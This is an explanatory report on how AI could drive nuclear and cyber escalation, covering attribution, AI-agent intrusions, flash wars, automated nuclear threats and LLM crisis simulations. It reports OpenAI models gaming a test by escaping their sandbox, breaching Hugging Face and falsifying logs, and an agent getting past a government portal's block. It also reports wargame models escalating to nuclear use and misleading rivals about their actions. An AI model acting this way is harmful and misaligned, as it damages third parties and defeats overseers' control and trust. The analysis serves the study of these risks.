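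Skilled attackers can also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code resembling that of North Korean hackers, and some analysts initially blamed North Korea. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) divides the question of who was behind an AI system's actions into three: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Answering one doesn't settle the others. For instance, an investigator might trace an agent to a Chinese company's model without learning whether the user was a soldier or a thief. According to the Tallinn Manual, a handbook by legal experts on how international law applies to cyber operations, even a trail that leads to a government's own machines is weak evidence of its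 involvement. Somebody else may have taken over the machines. Who commanded the deployment is often the hardest question, because the answer depends on orders that governments keep secret. The paper considers this question unanswerable from public evidence for Chinese operations, since no public record describes the chain of command.

Who a government believes ordered a cyberattack matters most for escalation. In 2021 a criminal group's attack led to the shutdown of the largest fuel pipeline on the American East Coast. President Biden said that the group was in Russia but that he had no evidence of the Russian government's involvement. Had he believed that Moscow ordered the attack, the same fuel shortage could have led to a crisis between the two states.

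### What AI agents add

AI agents let one team run many more operations at once. Anthropic estimated that in an espionage campaign it reported in November 2025, AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and people stepped in at only a few decision points.

More operations mean more chances for one to go wrong. Suppose each operation has a one in 10,000 chance of straying into a system that its commander would have wanted left alone. A unit that runs 100 operations a year has about a 1 per cent chance of such an accident each year. If AI agents let it run 100,000, it should expect ten accidents a year. The risk per operation could rise, or it could fall if a well-designed agent is more careful than a tired hacker. A larger number of operations can also mislead the victim. A defender who finds twenty intrusions in one night will probably suspect a coordinated attack, even if they are twenty routine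 attempts at spying.

Agents can also go beyond their instructions by choosing steps that the person who set the goal would have forbidden. Human hackers overstep too, but an investigator can ask what they were trying to achieve. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which profiles agents operating outside anyone's control, calls them a fundamentally new kind of threat actor and cautions that they don't have intentions in the way people do. A government investigating an intrusion may find that the only intention behind it was a harmless request from someone who didn't know the intrusion was happening.

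AI agents also make it harder for investigators to tell attackers apart. Analysts recognise established hacking groups largely by habits such as the tools they prefer and the order in which they do things. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that if several groups use the same AI agents, their intrusions will start to look the same, especially in the early stages. Defenders would most like to know who the intruder is during those stages.

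The company that runs a model may have records of what the model did, which is a partial remedy. Anthropic could attribute the 2025 campaign partly because the attackers used its service. The developer has no such records when attackers run a freely downloadable model on their own computers. Records may not help between rival states either, since Beijing has little reason to accept an American company's word that an intrusion was an accident.

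*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) goes further and warns that confident attribution could become impossible, and that covert AI-enabled activity could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the intermediate steps of escalation. These warnings are theoretical, and the incidents of 2026 support only part of them. Investigators did establish who was responsible, but too slowly to help in a crisis.

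### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a stronger unreleased one on 898 problems based on real software flaws. It had reduced the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with attacks, but the models were supposed to stay in a closed environment. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they got out on 11 July and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, where they found the answers to the test.

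From the outside, the Hugging Face breach looked like a serious attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to conceal their activity, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* reports that the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials. OpenAI (2026) adds that the models also got into four accounts on other online services, and attributes all this to an extreme focus on solving the test. A computer security specialist told Scientific American that the individual methods weren't new, but that the way the agent combined them and kept going into a live system stood out.

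Hugging Face's security team and software detected the intrusion, and the company shut the agents out after two days. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*, citing Reuters, puts detection about a week after the intrusion. On 16 July the company disclosed the breach and said an AI agent system was responsible, but that it didn't know which model the system used. It also told law enforcement.

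According to Willison, Hugging Face first tried to investigate the intrusion by analysing its logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company used open-source models instead. Meanwhile, OpenAI's security team had noticed unusual activity on its own side and contacted Hugging Face. On 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

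The victim contained the attack quickly but learned who was behind it only after the responsible party, OpenAI, came forward. OpenAI had good reasons to do so, but a government whose agent had strayed into a rival's military network would have good reasons to keep quiet, at least until it understood what had happened.

### The Australian health data portal

The second incident was a smaller intrusion into a government system, and it took much longer to come to light. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, OpenAI was using an internal agent without its usual safeguards to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then tried a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The portal blocked access to some information, but the agent found a way in and retrieved both public and non-public files.

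The agent did little harm. OpenAI found that it had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but no patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that ministers called the portal non-sensitive and the impact relatively minor. The agent had also created a small test file on the server. The file did no damage, but it showed that the agent could write to a government computer as well as read from it, and a suspicious defender would have noticed that.

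In this case, though, no defender noticed the breach. Australia learned of it only because OpenAI, after Hugging Face, went back through billions of its agents' test and training runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the breach | What happened |
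|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has a record of the incident |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails a government inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | 84 | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | 88 | Staff confirm that the portal was vulnerable |
| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it |
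| 24 September | 97 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay and ordered an inquiry into why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government was also slow, taking nine days to get the message from a public inbox to the people who would have to decide whether it was a national security matter.

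Australia is a close American ally, and nobody suspected Washington of ordering the break-in. If the agent had belonged to a Chinese company and the portal to the Pentagon, the incident would have looked far more suspicious, and a three-month silence would have seemed like concealment. Both incidents happened in calm conditions, so they offer little evidence of how a government would react during a military standoff. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which agents reached outside systems. The US–China incident channel agreed in September 2026 is partly a response to this type of accident.

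### When the network carries nuclear orders

In *Advancing human control of military AI* (Brookings, 2026), Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University set out American and Chinese views on which military uses of AI the two countries should accept. The Straits Times describes the experts' worry that one country's AI system could interfere with the other's nuclear command network, leaving that government minutes to decide whether it is under attack. Sisson says this could happen without an order if the system malfunctioned, went beyond its instructions or fell under a third party's control.

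In one hypothetical version of such a crisis, during a standoff over Taiwan, a Chinese military unit uses an AI agent to find out how American forces in the Pacific communicate. The unit instructs the agent to stay away from nuclear systems. The agent gets into a communications network that carries ordinary military traffic and, as a backup, messages to nuclear forces. Nothing on the machines marks them as nuclear. Shanahan explains that American nuclear command depends on systems on the ground, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and Jiang (2026) treats AI as a further source of entanglement among such systems. The agent could therefore enter a nuclear system while, as far as it could tell, following its instructions.

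Then a link to some of the bombers fails. The agent may have overloaded it, or an American technician may have disconnected it after discovering the intruder. American officers now have a broken nuclear link and a foreign intruder in the same network. An enemy planning a first strike would want to cut these links, and if a strike has begun, the officers have only minutes to respond.

If Washington called Beijing about an AI-run cyber operation, the officials who answered might know nothing about it, and the unit that launched the agent would know only what it had asked the agent to do. To find out what the agent did, someone would have to read its logs, which might be incomplete or, as at Hugging Face, false. For the first hour, Beijing's honest answer would probably be "we don't know", and a government that was attacking deliberately would say the same.

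The officers' evidence barely helps them tell an attack from a mishap. As with a missile alarm, the chance of an attack depends on how likely one seemed beforehand, and traces that either event would leave don't change it. Officers who thought a mishap three times as likely as an attack will still think so after studying the logs, so they will put the chance of an attack at 25 per cent. With the losses used earlier to illustrate crisis stability, that chance is high enough to make striking first look better than waiting.

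But this calculation leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence. The deadline of a few minutes applies only if missiles are on their way. American satellites and radars would normally show that they were not, and the president could then wait. The scenario is most dangerous when the intrusion also affects the warning sensors or the links that carry their data, because officers then lose the check that worked in 1979 and 1980. A leader who trusted the submarines at sea to survive could still wait, but might not want to risk the country on that judgment.

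China would be worse off if the roles were reversed, since its smaller arsenal and newer warning system would make its leaders less confident that they could safely wait. The United States' 2018 nuclear policy review listed attacks on nuclear command or warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead it to consider using nuclear weapons. That threat can deter governments from targeting these systems, but it can't stop an AI agent from entering one by mistake.

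### Why past cyber operations rarely led to military force

A large body of research, however, finds that cyber operations between states rarely escalate. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen count 272 publicly known operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Rivals mostly responded at a similar or lower level, or not at all, and no operation started a war. Israel bombed a building used by Hamas hackers in May 2019, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes.

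Cyber operations have helped leaders avoid military force. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off air strikes at the last moment, and US Cyber Command attacked Iranian computer systems instead.

In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue that cyber operations rarely escalate because good ones take a long time to prepare, so a government that wants to hit back often has nothing ready. AI agents weaken this explanation considerably. OpenAI's agents needed only a weekend to get deep into Hugging Face, and OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models increasingly sustain long, complex operations.

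A better reason for calm is that the damage from cyber operations is usually limited and often reversible, so it rarely seems to justify an armed attack. This still holds for most targets. Neither of the 2026 incidents hurt anybody, and faster break-ins alone don't make the damage worse. An agent that accidentally shut down a hospital would test this reasoning. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave VOA that example of what the new US–China channel might cover. The clearest exception is a nuclear command network, where even a brief and harmless interruption could be terrifying.

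Intelligence agencies also hold back because using secret access to a system tends to expose it. This restraint depends on access being scarce. If AI agents can easily regain lost access, commanders lose less by using it, and an agent pursuing a narrow goal won't consider the loss unless its designers have made it do so.

Secrecy has let governments ignore an intrusion or respond quietly, without the public demanding revenge. In principle, AI agents make this easier, because both sides might be glad to accept the excuse that software malfunctioned. But when a private company's agent is involved, the company may decide when the public finds out. The Australian documents show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. In a standoff between rivals, an early announcement could force a leader to take a public position before anyone knew the facts.

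Valeriano and his co-authors see restraint as partly a choice: rivals use cyber operations to put pressure on each other but stay below the level that would provoke war. An AI agent that oversteps its instructions has not made that calculation. NotPetya, Russian malware aimed at Ukraine in 2017, offers some reassurance. It spread around the world and, by a White House estimate, did about $10 billion of damage. It almost certainly went further than its makers needed, yet the response was sanctions and criminal charges. Washington took about eight months to blame Russia publicly, and the delay probably helped keep tempers down.

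The statistical record also offers limited reassurance about the future. If one operation in a thousand led to war, the chance of seeing no wars in 272 operations would still be about 76 per cent, so the count can't rule out a risk of that size. The true risk is surely much lower, because the count leaves out a great many secret operations. But a risk too small to notice over 272 operations could matter if AI agents carry out hundreds of thousands, including some that no person chose.

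Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found another source of restraint in survey experiments with the American public, published as *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019). Respondents were less willing to answer a cyberattack with military force than a conventional or nuclear attack that did the same damage. People seem to treat cyberattacks as a separate and less serious category. This could well extend to attacks by AI agents, perhaps more strongly if people see them as accidents, but the experiments didn't test that. They also didn't test how officials would respond when deciding under time pressure.

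More importantly, these studies are mostly about how states punish harm already done, whereas the danger in the nuclear-network case comes from fear of what happens next. (Schneider later built a wargame around hacked nuclear command systems.) A president who would not bomb a country over a broken communications link might still act if the failure looked like the first move of a nuclear attack, and past cyber operations include no known case of that kind. Erica Lonergan is more worried about AI than her work on hacking might suggest. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that bringing AI into the weapons and decisions of two nuclear-armed powers creates new and potentially destabilising risks, even if neither lets a machine decide on nuclear use.

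## Could machines escalate a conflict faster than leaders can stop it?

A president who receives a missile warning has at least a few minutes to decide how to respond. In a flash war, leaders would not have that time, because each side's automated systems would react to the other's before anyone could step in. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, observed that researchers had paid little systematic attention to how autonomous weapons might affect peace. Researchers have written far more since then, but no flash war has happened, so the idea still rests mainly on theory and on an analogy with stock market flash crashes.

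### The flash crash of 2010

In his book *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre compared the danger of machines escalating a conflict to the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. American share prices were already falling that afternoon when, at 2.32 pm, a fund company started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of E-Minis, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. According to the official investigation, the company had set the program to sell at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sped up.

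E-Mini futures fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, and shares followed. By 2.47 pm the Dow Jones index was about 9 per cent below its previous close, and most of that drop had come in the previous five minutes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* puts the losses at about $1 trillion. Most share prices had returned to normal levels by about 3 pm.

E-Minis stopped falling when a safeguard at the Chicago exchange automatically halted trading in them for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. Many investors had made the crash worse by selling as prices fell, though selling was sensible for each of them.

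A trading halt works because one body has authority over every trader, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points out. Rival states have no such body, so a state that paused its weapons would have to trust its enemy to do the same. Exchanges could also undo some of the damage from the 2010 flash crash by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but a navy can't undo the sinking of a ship. Deception would be worse in war, too. American prosecutors later charged a London trader with contributing to the crash by placing fake orders, and he pleaded guilty to fraud, though economists doubt that his orders had much effect. An enemy would have far more reason to feed false data to the other side's software.

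The comparison with financial trading overstates the danger of war in one respect. Trading orders take milliseconds, but missiles and drones take minutes to arrive, and armed forces run out of ammunition. Two sides could plausibly exchange blows every few seconds in cyber operations, radio jamming and close-range defence, but this is much less plausible in a campaign of long-range strikes.

### Why armed forces would hand over control

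People operating some defensive weapons already have very little time to act. A missile skimming the sea at twice the speed of sound reaches a ship less than 40 seconds after the ship detects it 25 kilometres away. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) discusses the Phalanx, a last-ditch defence on American warships, alongside the argument that shrinking reaction times could make human operators a liability.

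Horowitz and Scharre, writing for CNAS, describe how whole battles could become too fast for people to control. American writers call this "hyperwar", and Chinese writers call it a "battlefield singularity". Governments might end up fighting this way without wanting to. Robert Work, then the deputy US defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors built "Terminators" that made faster decisions, even if the decisions were bad. Horowitz and Scharre add that the same race for speed could happen with decision-support software, and that fighting at machine speed could make a war harder to end.

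Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person can and will overrule the machine. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that when a Patriot missile system shot down a British aircraft in 2003, its crew had one minute to override it. They trusted the system, and both people on the aircraft died. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law imagines a commander whose software reports Russian tanks crossing the Suwałki Gap, the strip of NATO territory between Belarus and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. The software also proposes several responses. With minutes to decide and no way to check the report, the commander's approval could become a formality.

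### A simple response loop

A simple calculation can show when fast responses become dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that two automated systems take turns responding to each other, each response takes two seconds, and a person needs 60 seconds to understand what is happening and intervene. The person can then intervene only after 30 rounds. If each response is r times as large as the last, the response after n rounds is rⁿ times the size of the first.

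| Each response compared with the last | After 5 rounds (10 seconds) | After 30 rounds (60 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.5 times the first | 237 times the first |
| 1.1 times | 1.6 times | 17 times |
| Equal | The same size | The same size |
| 0.9 times | 59 per cent | 4 per cent |

The machines in the top and bottom rows are equally fast, but in one case the person finds a battle and in the other an exchange that has almost died out. The response rule therefore matters as much as the speed. When each response is smaller than the last, faster machines are safer because they finish the exchange sooner.

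Slowing the machines does help when each response is larger than the last. If each one took six seconds, the person would arrive after ten rounds, when the response was about six times the first. With a forced pause every five rounds, the response would grow to only about 2.5 times the first before people could look at the situation. But if they let the systems resume under the same rules, the response would be back to 237 times the first after six bursts.

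The two sides may follow different rules. If one always answers with 1.2 times what it receives and the other with 0.8 times, each pair of responses shrinks the exchange by 4 per cent, and after 30 rounds it is about half its original size. One restrained side can therefore stop the loop if it accepts giving back less than it gets. Leaders sometimes accept this. When Donald Trump called off air strikes on Iran in 2019, he said that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone. A program would respond this way only if its designers had allowed for it.

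An escalation loop can also grow when both sides mean to be moderate. Suppose each side instructs its system to match the other's last attack exactly, but the system's sensors overestimate attacks by 20 per cent. Each response will then be 1.2 times as large as the last, even though both governments ordered a proportionate one.

Other design choices could have the same effect. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that a system built to maximise the chance of winning may treat escalation as the best immediate move, even if it leads to a wider war that neither side wants. James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen says in the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that an AI optimised for predefined goals may miss chances to de-escalate even when it is working correctly, because nobody designed it to build trust.

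No government can do this calculation for a real rival, because it doesn't know its rival's response rule. AI Frontiers argues that because states hide their AI capabilities, opposing military systems will probably first meet in a live crisis, where miscalculation is almost certain. That may be too pessimistic, since forces learn something about each other's habits from everyday encounters at sea and in the air. But those encounters show how systems behave in calm conditions, and a government may use different software in a crisis.

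The best recent evidence on speed comes from the 2026 war with Iran. AI Frontiers describes a cycle in which Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles or drones before American drones found and destroyed them. One military analysis called it a "90-second war" that went on for months. Rapid exchanges evidently don't have to escalate out of control. But the two sides were already at war, and Iran had no nuclear weapons and far weaker forces, so the case is a poor guide to a standoff between the United States and China.

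### Conflicts that skip steps

The loop represents a conflict as a single quantity that grows or shrinks smoothly. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, expects a less orderly process she calls "wormhole escalation", in which a dispute skips the middle rungs of Kahn's ladder. It jumps from a low-level confrontation, such as harassment or a disinformation campaign, to one in which leaders are considering nuclear weapons.

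According to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Hersman thinks machines could escalate a conflict faster than leaders can stop it even if no one gives an AI system complete control. Faked warning data could push leaders into a hasty decision, and a deepfake (a realistic forged video or recording) might convince them that the other side had already taken some drastic step. Entanglement between nuclear and conventional forces could also lead to escalation.

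Speed makes such jumps more likely by increasing the number of actions. Suppose each automated response has a 1 per cent chance of hitting something that the other side considers vital to its nuclear forces. The chance of at least one such hit is about 5 per cent after five responses and about 26 per cent after 30. These odds are the same even if each response is smaller than the last, so an exchange that seems to be dying down could still set off a nuclear crisis. A safeguard that measured only the intensity of the exchange would miss this danger.

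Wormhole escalation is a theory, and states skipped steps long before AI. Japan went from negotiations to the attack on Pearl Harbor in a single morning, and in May 2025 India went from its first missile strikes to attacking the Nur Khan air base in three days. Both jumps were deliberate. Hersman worries mainly about jumps that nobody chose. The evidence for those comes from older false alarms, such as the ones in 1979 and 1983, when people caught the error in time.

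### Automation as a way to make threats believable

Automation could also prevent a fight. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* explains that Horowitz studies how autonomous weapons increase speed and reduce human control. Less human control might help a government whose enemies doubt its threats by making those threats more believable.

Threats to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power are hard to believe because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. To show a way around this problem, the American strategist Thomas Schelling imagined two mountain climbers tied together. One of them can't credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but can move closer to the edge, and the other may give in before somebody slips. Such standoffs are usually compared to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses.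 If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Giving a computer launch authority could have a similar effect, because it would carry out the threat even if doing so were suicidal.

In a 2019 paper, Horowitz applied this to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States ordered a naval blockade to keep Soviet weapons out of Cuba. In Horowitz's version, President Kennedy has autonomous weapons programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that tries to get through. If Soviet leaders believe the weapons will fire without further orders, they can no longer hope that Kennedy will back down, and they may turn their ships back.

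Sending troops to a threatened ally works similarly, because an attacker can't advance without killing them and probably bringing their country into the war. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, calls the automated equivalent a tripwire. Sacks, who also uses the example of a blockade, argues that the outcome depends on whether the weapons behave predictably and whether the defender has made this clear.

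| | The defender's signal is clear | The defender's signal is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons are predictable** | Both sides know that crossing the line will bring an attack | The attacker doesn't know whether to believe the threat |
| **Weapons are unpredictable** | The defender is bluffing, and the attacker believes it | Neither side knows what the weapons will do |

Sacks considers the top left case the most stable. But it is hard to reach because the defender must prove to an enemy that its weapons are reliable without revealing how to defeat them.

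### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the theory on nuclear threats in experiments first reported in *Out of the Loop* (2025) and later published as *Delegating Destruction* (2026). Participants read about a fictional Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

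In one version of the scenario, Putin keeps the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch them automatically if Russian warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Participants in both groups read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's orders and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. They then estimated the chance of a Russian nuclear attack if NATO crossed the line, and said whether Britain should help cross it.

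In the first two of three rounds, members of the British public each saw one version. The wording in the second round was milder and no longer stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The third round used British members of parliament (MPs). Because there were so few of them, each saw both versions, in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
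|---|---|---|---|
| On the perceived chance of nuclear use | Up 12 percentage points | Up 13 points | None (about 39 per cent either way) |
| On support for crossing Russia's line | Lower | Lower, but possibly by chance | Down 9 points |
| On the perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up 13 points | Higher | No clear effect |

In the first round, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Russia's line, compared with 11 per cent of the others. Even so, 42 to 47 per cent of each group supported crossing it.

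Automation made the MPs more willing to back down but, puzzlingly, didn't make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters if the threat was unprecedented. Some MPs may also have adjusted their answers because they saw both versions and guessed what the researchers were comparing, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that finds such designs reliable.

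Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automated threats to backfire by making the public more hostile to Russia. Automated nuclear threats did raise support for military spending and reduce support for nuclear disarmament compared with a vague threat that didn't mention nuclear weapons. But they made no significant difference compared with an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control. The backlash therefore seems to come mostly from the nuclear threat itself, with automation adding little.

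### Why leaders may still refuse

The experiments don't test the hardest part of making such a threat, which is convincing an enemy that the system exists and is switched on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that outsiders could hardly verify such a system, because no state would share the code. If automated threats work, governments also have a reason to bluff about having them. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat needs only a reasonable chance of being real, and that a leader who is losing a war or distrusts the army might seem desperate enough to automate. They call the effects "meaningful but modest" and don't recommend that any state build such a system.

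The Soviet Union is the only state known to have built something close to an automatic nuclear launch system. It kept the system, called Perimeter, secret, so Perimeter could not frighten an enemy into backing down. The system became widely known in the West only after the Cold War. Perimeter also kept officers in the launch process, so it was less automatic than the system in the experiments.

Leaders dislike losing control, as Horowitz stresses in both the 2019 paper and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. The real blockade of Cuba shows why. On 25 October 1962 Kennedy let the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* through after it had identified itself. The next day the navy boarded a Lebanese-registered freighter that the Soviet Union had chartered, which showed the blockade was serious without confronting a Soviet crew. Weapons programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that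 crossed the line would have attacked the *Bucharest*. AI Frontiers notes that many of the most dangerous American options came up in the first frantic days of the crisis, and that advisers later discarded them. A program written in those days might have committed the United States to one of those options.

A false alarm would also be far more dangerous. With the automated threat in the Estonia scenario, a sensor error that looked like a NATO missile would trigger a nuclear launch, with no officer able to question it. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of such an accident might push the target to back down. That gives a reckless government a reason to build an unreliable system, or at least to let its enemies think it has one.

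The steering-wheel argument also works only if the other driver can still swerve. If NATO had automated its own response to an attack on Estonia, neither side could back down by changing its mind. Each would depend on the other's sensors working and on the two sets of instructions never triggering each other.

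## Do AI models escalate when they play national leaders?

Unlike an ordinary automated weapon, a large language model has no response rule written by its designers. How it responds to an attack depends on its training and on the wording of the request, so researchers have to put it in a simulated crisis to see what it does. Their results differ widely. In one test GPT-5.2 recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and in another it launched them in almost every run.

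Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues started this line of work with a study summarised in Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). Eight copies of the same model each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Every day, each copy chose up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear launch, and a separate model described the consequences. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes as far as nuclear use, though *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions outnumbered escalatory ones. The most aggressive was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained to give answers that people rate highly. Developers replaced all five models long ago, and the study matters today mainly because later researchers built on its design.

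### Payne's nuclear crisis games

The most detailed study of newer models is Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One has better technology and 1,944 warheads, while the other has 347 warheads and a much larger army, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

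Each turn had three steps. A model first assessed the situation, including how far it could trust its rival and how good its own forecasts were. It then predicted the rival's next action. Finally, it announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's announcement or action before choosing its own.

Payne adapted Kahn's escalation ladder into 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's cities. Each option had a score between −95 and 1,000. Payne gave the models a description of each option but not its score. The side that chose the higher-scoring option gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the scores was larger. A large enough lead in territory ended the game at once. Otherwise, the side with more territory at the end won.

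Payne's simulation also included accidents. When a side chose any nuclear-level action, even an announcement that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would replace it with an option one to three rungs higher. Only the side whose action was replaced was told that this was an accident.

### How far the models went

The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each of four levels of the ladder. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for military targets, usually near the fighting, while strategic ones threaten the rival's homeland and cities.

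| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side signalled with nuclear weapons in every game, and both sides did in 95 per cent of games. At least one side also reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, so the two figures are easy to mix up. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes the models as threatening strikes, while Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* describes them as carrying strikes out.

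The figures for tactical use are probably a little too high. They count every action scored 450 or more, including two threats against cities that involve no explosion. Claude once chose such a threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". Payne mentions three cases in which a side threatened strategic strikes when nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. Even without those cases, most games included nuclear use.

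Strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, by the fourth turn of a scenario in which its intelligence agencies reported that the rival was about to strike. The other two times, the accident rule escalated a less severe action that GPT-5.2 had chosen. It raised a final warning by one rung in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes by three rungs in the other.

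*strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the headlines this rule produced. The objection is fair because Payne set the accident rate and accidents could only make an action more extreme, so the ratio of two accidental wars to one deliberate war reflects the simulation's settings. Still, GPT-5.2 did choose positions from which an accidental escalation of a few rungs meant catastrophe.

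A model that had an accident could say so publicly, but some exploited the confusion instead. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned privately that it had opened a "'madman' window", because the rival might now expect unpredictable escalation. In another game, Claude reasoned that the rival's ignorance gave it cover for a deliberate nuclear move.

Claude's announcements were also systematically misleading. At low levels of the escalation ladder, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. At the middle and upper levels, it went further than announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. Its rivals never adjusted, although they could see the record of its recent moves.

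No model made a concession in more than 600 choices, although eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest option any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. The other side de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after only 18 per cent of actions at the tactical level or above.

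The rules partly explain this. A concession had a negative score, so a player who conceded lost territory whenever the other side did anything more forceful. Several scenario descriptions also warned that backing down would cause allies to defect or rivals to attack elsewhere, and the scoring didn't reward peace. People might have been stubborn under these rules too, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

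### What the deadline did

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Results differed greatly between the two groups, most of all for GPT-5.2.

| | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's typical (median) peak score | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2's wins against the other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude's wins | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
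| Gemini's wins | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

A score of 175 means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward without using them, and 900 lies between threatening the rival's cities and giving a final warning. In a game without a deadline, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns, and neither went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in every game. Its rivals had come to expect restraint. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would launch an all-out conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes.

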